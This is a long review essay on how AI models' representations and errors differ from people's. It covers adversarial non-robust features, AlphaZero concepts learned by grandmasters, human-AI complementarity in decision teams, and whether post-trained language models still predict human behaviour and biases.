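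Some evidence also suggests that similarity to the brain can still help much larger models. The 2026 review describes an experiment on ten language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Researchers pushed each model's internal activity along directions that it shared with brain scans of people doing various tasks, and reasoning accuracy rose by 13 percentage points in the best case. This is consistent with the gains Merlin and Toneva got from brain training, and hard to reconcile with the idea that brain-like structure hinders a model once it is good at language.

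### Patterns that people cannot see

The brain comparisons can show that a model differs from people, but not whether the difference contains knowledge. *Adversarial examples*, inputs altered to make a model fail, are a better place to look. In a well-known case, tiny changes to a photograph of a panda made a network label it a gibbon, while people could see no difference. Many researchers took such failures as evidence that networks had learned nonsense.

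*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that image-recognition networks respond to real patterns, called *non-robust features*. These patterns help predict what is in a picture, but people can't see them, and small changes to the picture can reverse them.

In their main experiment, the researchers used photographs that had been altered to make a network mislabel them. The network might label a dog as a cat, for example, though a person would still see a dog. The researchers then trained a second network only on these photographs, each paired with the first network's wrong label. To a person, every label would look like a mistake. Yet the second network labelled ordinary photographs correctly at a high rate. It had learned to recognise cats from pictures of dogs, so the altered pictures must have contained patterns that are invisible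 to people and also occur in real photographs of cats.

In another experiment, the researchers built a training set without the non-robust features. Networks trained on it were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. A network that ignores everything people can't see therefore seems to lose some useful information.

One critic objected that the wrong labels came from a network that had learned from correct labels, so information could have leaked from the first network to the second. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that only the non-robust features could have carried it. This seems right, because the visible parts of each picture didn't match its label.

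Later papers narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, under which a feature is really useful only if a model can learn good general representations from features of that kind alone. It concludes that the features behind adversarial examples fail this test. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use patterns in the data from those that exploit a blind spot in one network, which it calls "adversarial bugs". Presumably only the engineers who have to fix these bugs can learn anything from them.

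### Telling a discovery from an artefact

A 2020 philosophical reply to Ilyas and colleagues raised the possibility that some non-robust features are *artefacts*. An artefact is a regular pattern that comes from the way an instrument interacts with the world, and it can be useful. For example, the horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch. A naive listener may conclude that the horn itself has changed, but a listener who knows about the Doppler effect can use the drop to estimate the train's speed.

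A mathematical example is closer to what a network might do. We can approximate a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1 by adding up smooth waves:

f(x) ≈ (4/π)(sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …)

The sum overshoots to about 1.18 just beside each jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot and moves it closer to the jump, but no finite number of waves removes it. The overshoot is useful for locating the jump accurately but not for measuring the signal's height, since the signal never goes above 1. In a recording of a heartbeat, it could help a doctor time the beats, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause a serious mistake.

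Non-robust features could be artefacts of the training data, but they could also be real patterns that human senses miss. Similarly, many birds have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three. A patch of feathers that looks dull to us may look vivid to them because they can see a real difference that we can't.

A model's features may be worth trusting even when people find them unnatural. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things that are green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as it fits "green", and Goodman could find no better reason for preferring "green" than habit. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice features that helped their ancestors survive. That is a decent reason to trust our sense of similarity about fruit and predators, but a much weaker reason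 to trust it about protein folding. Quine himself expected mature sciences to stop relying on it.

One way to test a non-human feature is to try it on data from a different source. A model that relies on watermarks will do badly on photographs without them. A feature that still predicts well across different cameras, places and years is more likely to reflect something about the objects in the photographs.

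Researchers can also train several networks with different designs on the same question. If a feature appears in only one design, that design may have produced it. Agreement between designs is weaker evidence when the networks share training data, as they often do, because they could all learn the same watermark. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, which could be because the networks learned a real pattern in the data or because they share an artefact.

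The best test is to find out where the feature comes from. Some early image generators left a faint checkerboard in their pictures. Researchers traced it to the step size of one operation in the network, changed the operation, and got smoother pictures. Few non-robust features have such a clear explanation. Until the others do, a reasonable policy is to use them where someone can check the result independently and to be careful elsewhere.

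### Teaching grandmasters

People can sometimes check a model's output without understanding how the model produced it. They can compare a predicted protein structure with a laboratory measurement, and they can see who won a game of Go. Some people object to relying on knowledge we can't understand, on the grounds that we can't check it. This objection is stronger when there is no quick test. If a model recommends a treatment whose effects take ten years to appear, for example, a doctor would want to examine the reasons for the recommendation.

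Another reply is that people may be able to learn the model's concepts. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its representations, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have.

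They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space, written as a list of numbers, v. If the network's activity in a position is z, the score v · z shows how strongly the concept is present. They chose positions where a strong version of AlphaZero and a slightly weaker one disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered. They then searched for a simple v, with most entries zero, that scored the preferred continuation higher at each step. They also reversed the comparison to search for concepts that AlphaZero avoided.

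This method produces many candidate concepts, and most are useless or already known. To find the useful ones, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. The student had to disagree with the finished program on more than 80% of the positions that illustrated a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Students trained on positions from one concept improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

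To check that the remaining concepts were new, the researchers tried to reconstruct each one from the patterns in AlphaZero's games and from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. This measure is sensible, but it shows only that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. A grandmaster might know an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

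Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
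| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle gives a sense of what they were learning. A grandmaster suggested moving a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3 anyway. The detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, or nine points for six in the usual point system. White is better after this exchange if the pawn is on h6, but lost otherwise. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess, but the way AlphaZero combined them was unfamiliar.

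The result is promising, but the study was tiny and had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned a more general lesson, to look for strange moves when solving AlphaZero's puzzles. They think this is less likely for players who look for strange moves all the time. A second group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to test this, as the researchers had already done with the student networks. Finding AlphaZero's move also doesn't show that a player could explain why it works or notice when it doesn't.

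### Go after AlphaGo

A much larger but less controlled body of evidence comes from Go, where players have had years to learn from machines. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the best move. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

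Players also started to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first new move in a game scored about 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so new moves scored only about 0.09 points lower on average.

Memorising the programs' favourite moves can't easily explain all of the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, and found that these had improved too. Moves after the 20th had also improved, and by that point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the records had played before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommendations.

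The improvement is probably real, though KataGo also does the scoring, so a player who picks up a program's style may score a little better for that reason alone. What the players learned is less clear. They may have acquired new concepts, or used the programs to find out which of their old beliefs were wrong. Either would be valuable, but only new concepts would show that people had taken on part of a machine's representation.

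### Words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, and the researchers never had to put AlphaZero's concepts into words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will need new words for such concepts. If we describe a machine's concept with the nearest human word, we are likely to miss what makes it different. The paper calls for words general enough to reuse in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

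As a demonstration, they gave a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made the answers more varied. Both words let people direct the model more precisely, but length and variety are already human concepts. Teaching people a word for a machine's concept is harder, because somebody has to work out what the word covers. Schut and colleagues paired the bishop move with a second puzzle based on the same AlphaZero concept, and admitted that it was unclear exactly what the two had in common.

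## Do people and models work better together when they differ?

The grandmasters had to learn AlphaZero's ideas to benefit from them. But a model can also help people who never learn its concepts, by making different mistakes from theirs. *Complementarity* means that a person and a model together do better than either would alone.

Suppose a doctor and a model diagnose the same 100 patients, and each gets 80 right. If they fail on the same 20 patients, the model adds nothing. If their errors are independent, both are right on about 64 patients, only the doctor on about 16, only the model on another 16, and neither on about 4. Someone who picked the correct diagnosis whenever either had it would reach about 96%.

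That 96% is a ceiling. The doctor and the model disagree about 32 patients. Tossing a coin for each one would settle 16 correctly, for an overall accuracy of 80%. Choosing correctly in three out of four would give 88%.

The task gets harder when one partner is more accurate. If the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 70%, again with independent errors, they disagree about 34 patients out of 100, and the model is right about 27 of those. Always following the model gives 90% accuracy. To beat that, the doctor has to choose correctly in more than 79% of the disagreements.

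*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgements may not be independent, because both rely on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions.

### Mixed pairs and matched pairs

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out when a person and a model perform better together than two people or two models. This is a stricter test than beating each partner alone, because two people with different levels of confidence can do better than one person alone.

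In their theory, each partner gives every possible answer a hidden score. Let *a* be how far the right answer's score tends to stand out, σ the amount of noise, and ρ the correlation between the two partners' scores. A pair's accuracy rises with a quantity *r*. For two partners of the same kind,

r = (a/σ) √(2 / (1 + ρ)).

For a person H and a model M with equal noise,

r = (1/σ) √((a<sub>H</sub>² + a<sub>M</sub>² − 2ρ a<sub>H</sub>a<sub>M</sub>) / (1 − ρ²)).

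To estimate the correlations, the researchers had 145 people and five image classifiers sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and ovens. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, but about 0.7 between two people or two classifiers. With equal skill (a = σ = 1), these figures give the mixed pair an *r* of 1.20 and the matched pairs 1.08. Different errors can also make up for some difference in skill. If the person is weaker, the mixed pair stays ahead of two models until the person's *a* falls to about 0.79, or about 0.42 with a person-model correlation of zero.

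On the most distorted photographs, mixed pairs averaged 63.6% accuracy when the researchers combined only their answers, and 74.8% when they also used both partners' confidence and a record of the mistakes each tended to make. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be as independent of human judgement as possible, and they note that this conflicts with the aim of building models that imitate human thinking. However, they measured correlations between judgements, so their evidence for keeping differences in representation is indirect.

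Language models show a similar pattern. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists of five in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed. Adding one physician's diagnoses to a model's improved the results for all five models, even though four of them were better than the average physician. When both were wrong, two models were also more likely to give the same wrong diagnosis than a model and a physician were.

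Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, asked neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models to tell a study's real abstract from a version with altered results. The models did slightly better than the neuroscientists, but adding a person improved every team of models. When the judgments were combined without confidence ratings, the benefit was no longer reliable. The researchers deliberately left out the strongest models, because a team can't improve on a model that is never wrong. Current models are far stronger than any in these three studies, so the size of the gains probably doesn't carry over to them.

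### Why following the more confident partner can fail

In all three studies, the judgements were combined by a formula fitted to cases with known answers. A simpler approach is to follow whichever partner is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this can go wrong even if both partners are perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that events they call 90% likely happen 90% of the time.

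Suppose a doctor and a model each estimate the chance that a patient has a disease, for 15 patients. Both put it at 90% for nine patients, who all have the disease, and at 20% for four patients, one of whom has it. For the 14th patient, the model's estimate is 90% and the doctor's is 20%. For the 15th, the estimates are reversed. Neither of these last two patients has the disease.

Both partners are calibrated. Of the ten patients each partner puts at 90%, nine have the disease, and of the five each puts at 20%, one does. Each partner is right about 13 of the 15 patients. But following the more confident partner when the two disagree gets both disputed patients wrong, and only 12 right overall. Calibration describes a partner's average reliability, which may be quite different from its reliability in a dispute.

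The theorem covers every fixed rule for turning the partners' calibrated estimates into a yes or no. Any such rule can do worse than the less accurate partner unless it in effect always follows the same one. The only exception is that it can follow the other partner when that partner is completely certain, so it is safe to put one partner in charge and let the other overrule only obvious mistakes. Relying more on the second partner requires independent errors or a record of how past disagreements turned out.

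### Being useful and being trusted

Good advice is also useless if people ignore it. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that the differences that make a model useful can also make people trust it less.

The paper divides a person's cases into those where the person feels confident and those where the person feels unsure. In its theory, a confident person ignores the model, while an unsure person follows it with a probability equal to the share of confident cases in which the model agreed with them. The designer therefore wants the model to match the person's answers in the confident cases, which the paper calls alignment, and to be correct in the unsure cases, which it calls complementarity.

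For example, suppose that in the unsure cases the person alone would be right 50% of the time and the model 90%. If the model always agrees with the person in the confident cases, *r* is 1 and the team gets 90% of the unsure cases right. If it disagrees in 30% of the confident cases, *r* is 0.7 and the team gets 78% of the unsure cases right.

Human mistakes make it harder for a model to both agree with people when they are confident and help them when they are unsure. If a person is right in 90% of the cases where they are confident, a model that is always correct will disagree with them in the other 10% and lose some of their trust. To always agree, it would have to learn the person's mistakes. Because the same parameters also produce its answers in the unsure cases, learning those mistakes can make it worse where the person needs help.

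The theorem puts a lower bound on the price of alignment, defined as the increase in complementarity loss for each unit of alignment loss removed:

price ≥ (λ/κ) × (d<sub>c</sub>/d<sub>a</sub>) × (−cos φ), where κ = 2α − 1.

Here α is the person's accuracy in the confident cases, and d<sub>a</sub> and d<sub>c</sub> are the distances from the model's settings to the best settings for alignment and for complementarity. The angle φ measures how much the two objectives conflict, and λ depends on how sharply the two losses curve. As the model approaches the best settings for alignment, d<sub>a</sub> shrinks towards zero and the bound rises without limit, provided the objectives still conflict. The bound also rises when the person is less accurate. Lowering α from 0.95 to 0.6 makes it 4.5 times as high, if nothing else changes.

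Amin and colleagues' conclusion that "one model is not enough" seems too strong. Their proof covers simple models, such as logistic regression, and assumes that the two objectives have different best settings. A more flexible model could learn to distinguish the kinds of case and answer each accordingly.

Their own solution does something similar with two specialist models. They train one to copy people's answers when people are confident, and the other to be correct when people are unsure. For each new case, the system shows the recommendation of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't need a measure of the person's confidence. They tested this on photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse.

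| System | Model alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned specialist | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary specialist | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Both specialists, with routing | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The person alone scored 65.1%. The best team combined the person with both specialists and scored six points higher than the person with the standard model. But the two specialists scored 82.6% without the person, so adding the person lowered their score. Only the complementary specialist and the single model trained for team accuracy achieved complementarity in the usual sense, where the team outperforms both the person alone and the model alone.

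The people in this test were also simulated. The researchers based the simulated people's answers and confidence on a pilot study but took the rule about trust from the theory, so the test can't show that agreement earns trust. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, describes research in which people used AI advice more when it complemented their own expertise, though they did not always trust the AI more. The rule treats trust and use as the same thing. It also assumes that a confident person never listens to the model, so the model can copy that person's mistakes without making the result worse. A real doctor might take a second look when a model disagrees, and the aligned specialist would not prompt one.

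### The record of real teams

Experiments with real people have been rather disappointing. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

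The same researchers later used a system of AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results could be used for the second comparison, and excluding outlying experiments reduced the gap to −0.20. Still, the two reviews found effects in the same direction despite having almost no studies in common.

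In the 2024 analysis, how well teams did depended heavily on whether the person or the model was better alone. Teams did better than either partner alone when the person was better (g = 0.46), and worse than the model alone when the model was better (g = −0.54). The person made the final decision in nearly all of the experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the model.

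In one set of experiments, people and a model working together did better than either alone on one task but not on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the model 73% and the team 69%. In classifying images of birds, people scored 81%, the model 73% and the team 90%. If the errors of people and the model were independent, people needed to choose correctly in about 69% of disagreements over hotel reviews for the team to beat the model alone, and they did so in about 60%. For birds, they needed to choose correctly in about 61% for the team to beat people alone, and they did so in about 86%.

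Doctors can have the same trouble. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Each physician had to decide when to believe the model, whereas in Zöller and colleagues' study a formula weighed the human and AI diagnoses.

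*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should be involved at all if following the model every time would give better results, leaving aside legal and ethical reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest one possible reason, that average accuracy can hide rare but very serious errors. A person who catches a few of these may be worth involving even if average accuracy falls.

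### Knowing when to defer

People who work together learn who knows what. A senior doctor can often guess which cases a junior will find hard, because the senior once found them hard too. Such guesses are much less reliable with a model, which may handle an obscure disease and then fail on a case that looks routine. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, note that people often misunderstand how a system behaves and treat fluent answers as evidence that it is right. They argue that developers should train models to complement people over a series of interactions, instead of imitating them or pleasing them one answer at a time.

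The differences that make a model's errors different from ours can therefore also make them harder to anticipate. Teams can work around this by dividing the work in advance, so that nobody has to decide case by case. The 2026 analysis found that teams with some division of labour did better relative to the stronger partner, although this might reflect other features of those experiments. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks beforehand, too few to settle whether doing so helps.

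Another way is to make the model's confidence easier to use. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this in a card game with 703 people. Participants saw 21 of the 65 cards in a pile and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their guess. The researchers varied which cards people saw to control how well their confidence fitted with the AI's. The fit was good if, whenever both the person and the AI were more confident of red in one case than in another, red was at least as likely in that case.

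Participants whose first guess was wrong ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often when the fit was good. But changing the cards also changed how misleading people's own evidence was. In a cleaner comparison, where the cards stayed the same and only the AI's estimates changed, the improvement was about two points.

A good fit should also make it easier to learn from experience. Someone with four levels of confidence, working with a model that has ten, may have to learn separately what to do in each of 40 combinations. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that with a perfect fit, the person needs to learn only one cut-off for each of their four levels, such as "if I'm unsure, act when the model is above 60%". Its tests on data from two earlier experiments suggest that assuming a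 perfect fit can still help when the fit is imperfect. The theory assumes that people find out the right answer after every case, which many doctors and judges never do.

Just showing people more information seems less reliable. In the 2024 analysis, neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but may not have caused them.

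This evidence suggests that people and models work better together when they make different errors, and worse when people find the model's confidence and reasons hard to interpret. Training a model to be more human-like could make it easier to interpret but also make its errors more like people's. For example, when Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained vision models, the models' uncertainty became more like people's, but a model that is unsure whenever people are can't help much with the cases they find hard. A good partner's "90% sure" should mean what a person would take it to mean, and the model should often be sure about cases where people are unsure.

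## Should a model reproduce human errors and biases?

A model whose mistakes differ from people's may be a good partner, but it is a poor stand-in for a person. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, give the example of two medical treatments, one with a 10% mortality rate and the other with a 90% survival rate. The risks are identical, but most people prefer the second because it sounds better, which psychologists call a *framing effect*. An assistant that advises patients should tell them the treatments are equally risky. A *simulator*, a model researchers use to predict people's behavior, should predict that most patients will choose the second.

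Good simulators of people would be useful. Trainee psychiatrists could practise on simulated patients, and governments could get some idea of how people will respond to a policy before introducing it. But researchers mostly use ordinary chatbots as simulators, and companies train chatbots to be assistants.

This training usually has two stages. A company first trains a *base model* to predict the next word in a huge collection of text that contains many human mistakes. It then trains the base model further to follow instructions, reason step by step or interpret images, producing a *post-trained model*. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how the second stage affects behavioural alignment, the match between a model's answers and people's.

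### Predicting 25.9 million responses

Psych-201 contains transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session. In one experiment, people saw strings of letters and pressed E if the string was an English word or R if it was not. One participant pressed R for "seaplane". A good simulator of people would give that mistake some probability, even though a good assistant would press E.

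The researchers scored each prediction as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what the person actually did. A model that gives the person's choice 80% scores 0.22, one that gives it 50% scores 0.69, and one that gives it 1% scores 4.6. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557, equivalent to giving every actual response a probability of about 21%. Some experiments allow far more than two responses, so 21% is a better result than it may seem.

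Binz and colleagues then compared post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their base models. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The average gap (Cohen's *d*) was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models.

These effects are small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.14 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the base model beats one from the reasoning model about 54% of the time. The effect is more notable for its consistency than its size, and it seems to be growing. The gap for instruction-trained Qwen models was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations, so the change comes from the second stage of training.

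Post-training reduced the match between models and humans in every area of psychology that Binz and colleagues examined, most of all in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. They suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language, and that reasoning training replaces human shortcuts with correct answers. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

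Overconfidence in the post-trained models can't account for all of the gap, though it could contribute. Suppose 70% of people choose option A. A model that gives A a probability of 70% will have an average log loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 99% will have an average of 1.39, even though both correctly treat A as the more popular choice. But if overconfidence were the whole explanation, the two kinds of model would be equally good at predicting each person's most likely response, and the post-trained models were worse at this too.

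### Personas and retraining

Researchers often try to make a chatbot more human-like by giving it a *persona*, a description of the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues tested this by placing a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, and any recorded diagnoses or questionnaire answers. The interview made almost no difference to the predictions (*d* = −0.02 to *d* = 0.02), and the effect was no larger in experiments on child and adolescent development, where age is known to matter.

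Personas may still make a simulated *population* more realistic, but the experiment did not test this. The models were also given each participant's earlier responses in the session, which may have provided most of the information a persona could add. For example, someone who has gambled on ten trials in a row will probably gamble on the eleventh, whatever their age.

Richer information about a person does seem to help when a model is trained to use it. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Chiron, to predict people's withheld answers from their other answers or their writing. Across 29 kinds of behaviour, its accuracy averaged 50.4%, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general-purpose models.

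Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a Llama model further trained on human responses from Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur matched people better by an average of *d* = 0.28, about twice the loss from reasoning training. Further training can therefore make a model more or less human-like, depending on what the model is trained to do.

### What people approve of and what they do

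Post-training commonly rewards answers that people rate highly. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) argue in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* that this teaches models the behaviour people endorse, which may be quite different from how people behave.

The researchers compared 120 base models with post-trained models from the same developers, using 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In some games, people bargained over money or haggled over a price. In others, they decided over 20 rounds whether to believe a seller's claims, or played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a similar game. For each decision, the researchers recorded the probability a model gave each option, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. They then checked which model's predictions in each pair correlated better with what people did.

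| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and similar | 81 | 13 |
| **All games with several rounds** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The margins were also often large. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's correlation was typically 0.36 higher in bargaining and 0.43 higher in price negotiation. The researchers left out comparisons in which either model gave too little probability to the permitted answers, or in which both predicted badly. That removed about half of the 480 comparisons, but the base models also led under every other cut-off they tried.

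The most informative results are for one-shot games and lotteries, where people made a single decision with no history behind it. The post-trained models did better there and in the first round of the longer games. In bargaining, they led by 61 to 32 in round one, but the base models led by 82 to 4 afterwards. This is evidence that post-training didn't just damage the models, since damage should have made them worse everywhere.

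Shapira and colleagues think this is because people depart further from approved behaviour once they have a history with an opponent. They bluff, bear grudges and punish unfair offers. In the first round, there is nothing to punish yet. A standard result about training on ratings shows how a model could lose sight of such behaviour. If the base model gives behaviour *x* a probability of π₀(x), and raters give it a reward of r(x), then the ideal post-trained model gives it a probability of

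π(x) ∝ π₀(x) e<sup>r(x)/β</sup>,

where β controls how closely the model stays to the base model. Suppose people cooperate 60% of the time and retaliate 40%, and the base model has learned this correctly. If raters give cooperation a reward of 1 and retaliation 0, and β is 0.5, the post-trained model will expect cooperation about 92% of the time.

I would separate two claims here that the word "normative" runs together.

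Behaviour can be normative because people approve of it or because game theory treats it as the rational choice, and the two sometimes conflict. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, raters would presumably approve of cooperating, but a player always earns more by defecting. In the one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer than the base models' to the *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. People's choices were fairly close to it too, with a correlation of 0.62. This suggests that the post-trained models had learned textbook answers at least as much as socially approved behaviour. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that one-shot games are common in textbooks, which may be part of the explanation.

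The human players also played against language models, though most did not know it, and people might play differently against each other. The lottery result is also hard to reconcile with Psych-201, where post-training reduced the match with human behaviour in every area, including risky choice. The difference may come from the measures, because Binz and colleagues' score penalises overconfidence, which mostly doesn't affect a correlation. Many Psych-201 transcripts also contain a long history of earlier choices, and Shapira and colleagues would expect base models to do better in those cases.

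### Having a bias and knowing about it

A doctor can know that patients are swayed by survival rates without being swayed herself. Similarly, a model could give unbiased advice and still predict people's biases accurately. If post-trained models could do this, there would be little conflict between being a good assistant and being a good simulator, because users could ask the assistant what most people would do.

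When Shapira and colleagues told the models to predict what a human would do in bargaining and price negotiation, the base models still led by 105 to 3.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, found a similar problem with gambles. Suppose someone can take $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so someone maximising expected value would take it, but plenty of people would prefer the $5. The researchers asked models to predict people's choices in thousands of problems like this. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice of higher expected value, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

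A model that overestimates how well people reason can also lose games. In "guess the number", each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as half. If everyone reasoned perfectly, they would all pick 0. But in a classic experiment nobody did, and only 6% picked a number below 10. If the average is 30, the target is 15, and a player who picks 0 will probably lose. In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues had five models play against descriptions of the opponents from earlier experiments. The models generally treated their opponents as more sophisticated than human players had. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* adds that they often lost as a result. However, Alekseenko and colleagues cite a game about requesting money in which models reasoned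 less deeply than people.

There is better news for post-trained models in *SimBench*, by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), which asks how a whole group of people would answer a question. Its score compares a model's error with that of a uniform guess:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / uniform guess's error).

For example, suppose 70% of a group answer yes. A uniform guess of 50% is off by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 80% is off by 10, half as much, so it scores 50. The actual benchmark instead averages the uniform guess's error over each dataset.

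The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model scored 15.9. In a fairer comparison, within one model family, the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.6, about twice its base model's 13.3. Post-training raised scores on questions where most people agree but lowered them on questions where people are divided. This pattern is consistent with post-training concentrating a model's predictions on popular answers.

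Hu and colleagues asked post-trained models to write down percentages, such as "Option A: 30%", because this worked much better than using their next-word probabilities. A model may therefore have information about people that doesn't show up in its own choices. Models do seem able to represent a bias in others without having it themselves, but not reliably. Post-trained models can often describe a group's opinions, but they do much worse at predicting what a particular person will do after several rounds with an opponent. All of these models are at least a generation old, and more capable ones might do better at both.

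### Why an assistant needs to understand mistakes

An assistant often has to infer what people want from their behavior. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions* (2021) describes this as running a model of human decisions backwards. A *forward model* predicts choices from preferences, and an *inverse model* infers preferences from choices. If the forward model is wrong about how people make mistakes, the inferred preferences will be wrong too.

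Suppose an employee has stayed in her company's default pension plan. Before learning this, an assistant thinks she is equally likely to want the default or a different plan, and it assumes that anyone who wants the default will stay in it. If only 5% of those who want a different plan fail to switch, the probability that she wants the default is 1/(1 + 0.05), or about 95%. But if 60% fail to switch because the forms are tedious, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.6), or about 63%. In the second case, an assistant that expects people to act rationally will be far too sure that she wants the default.

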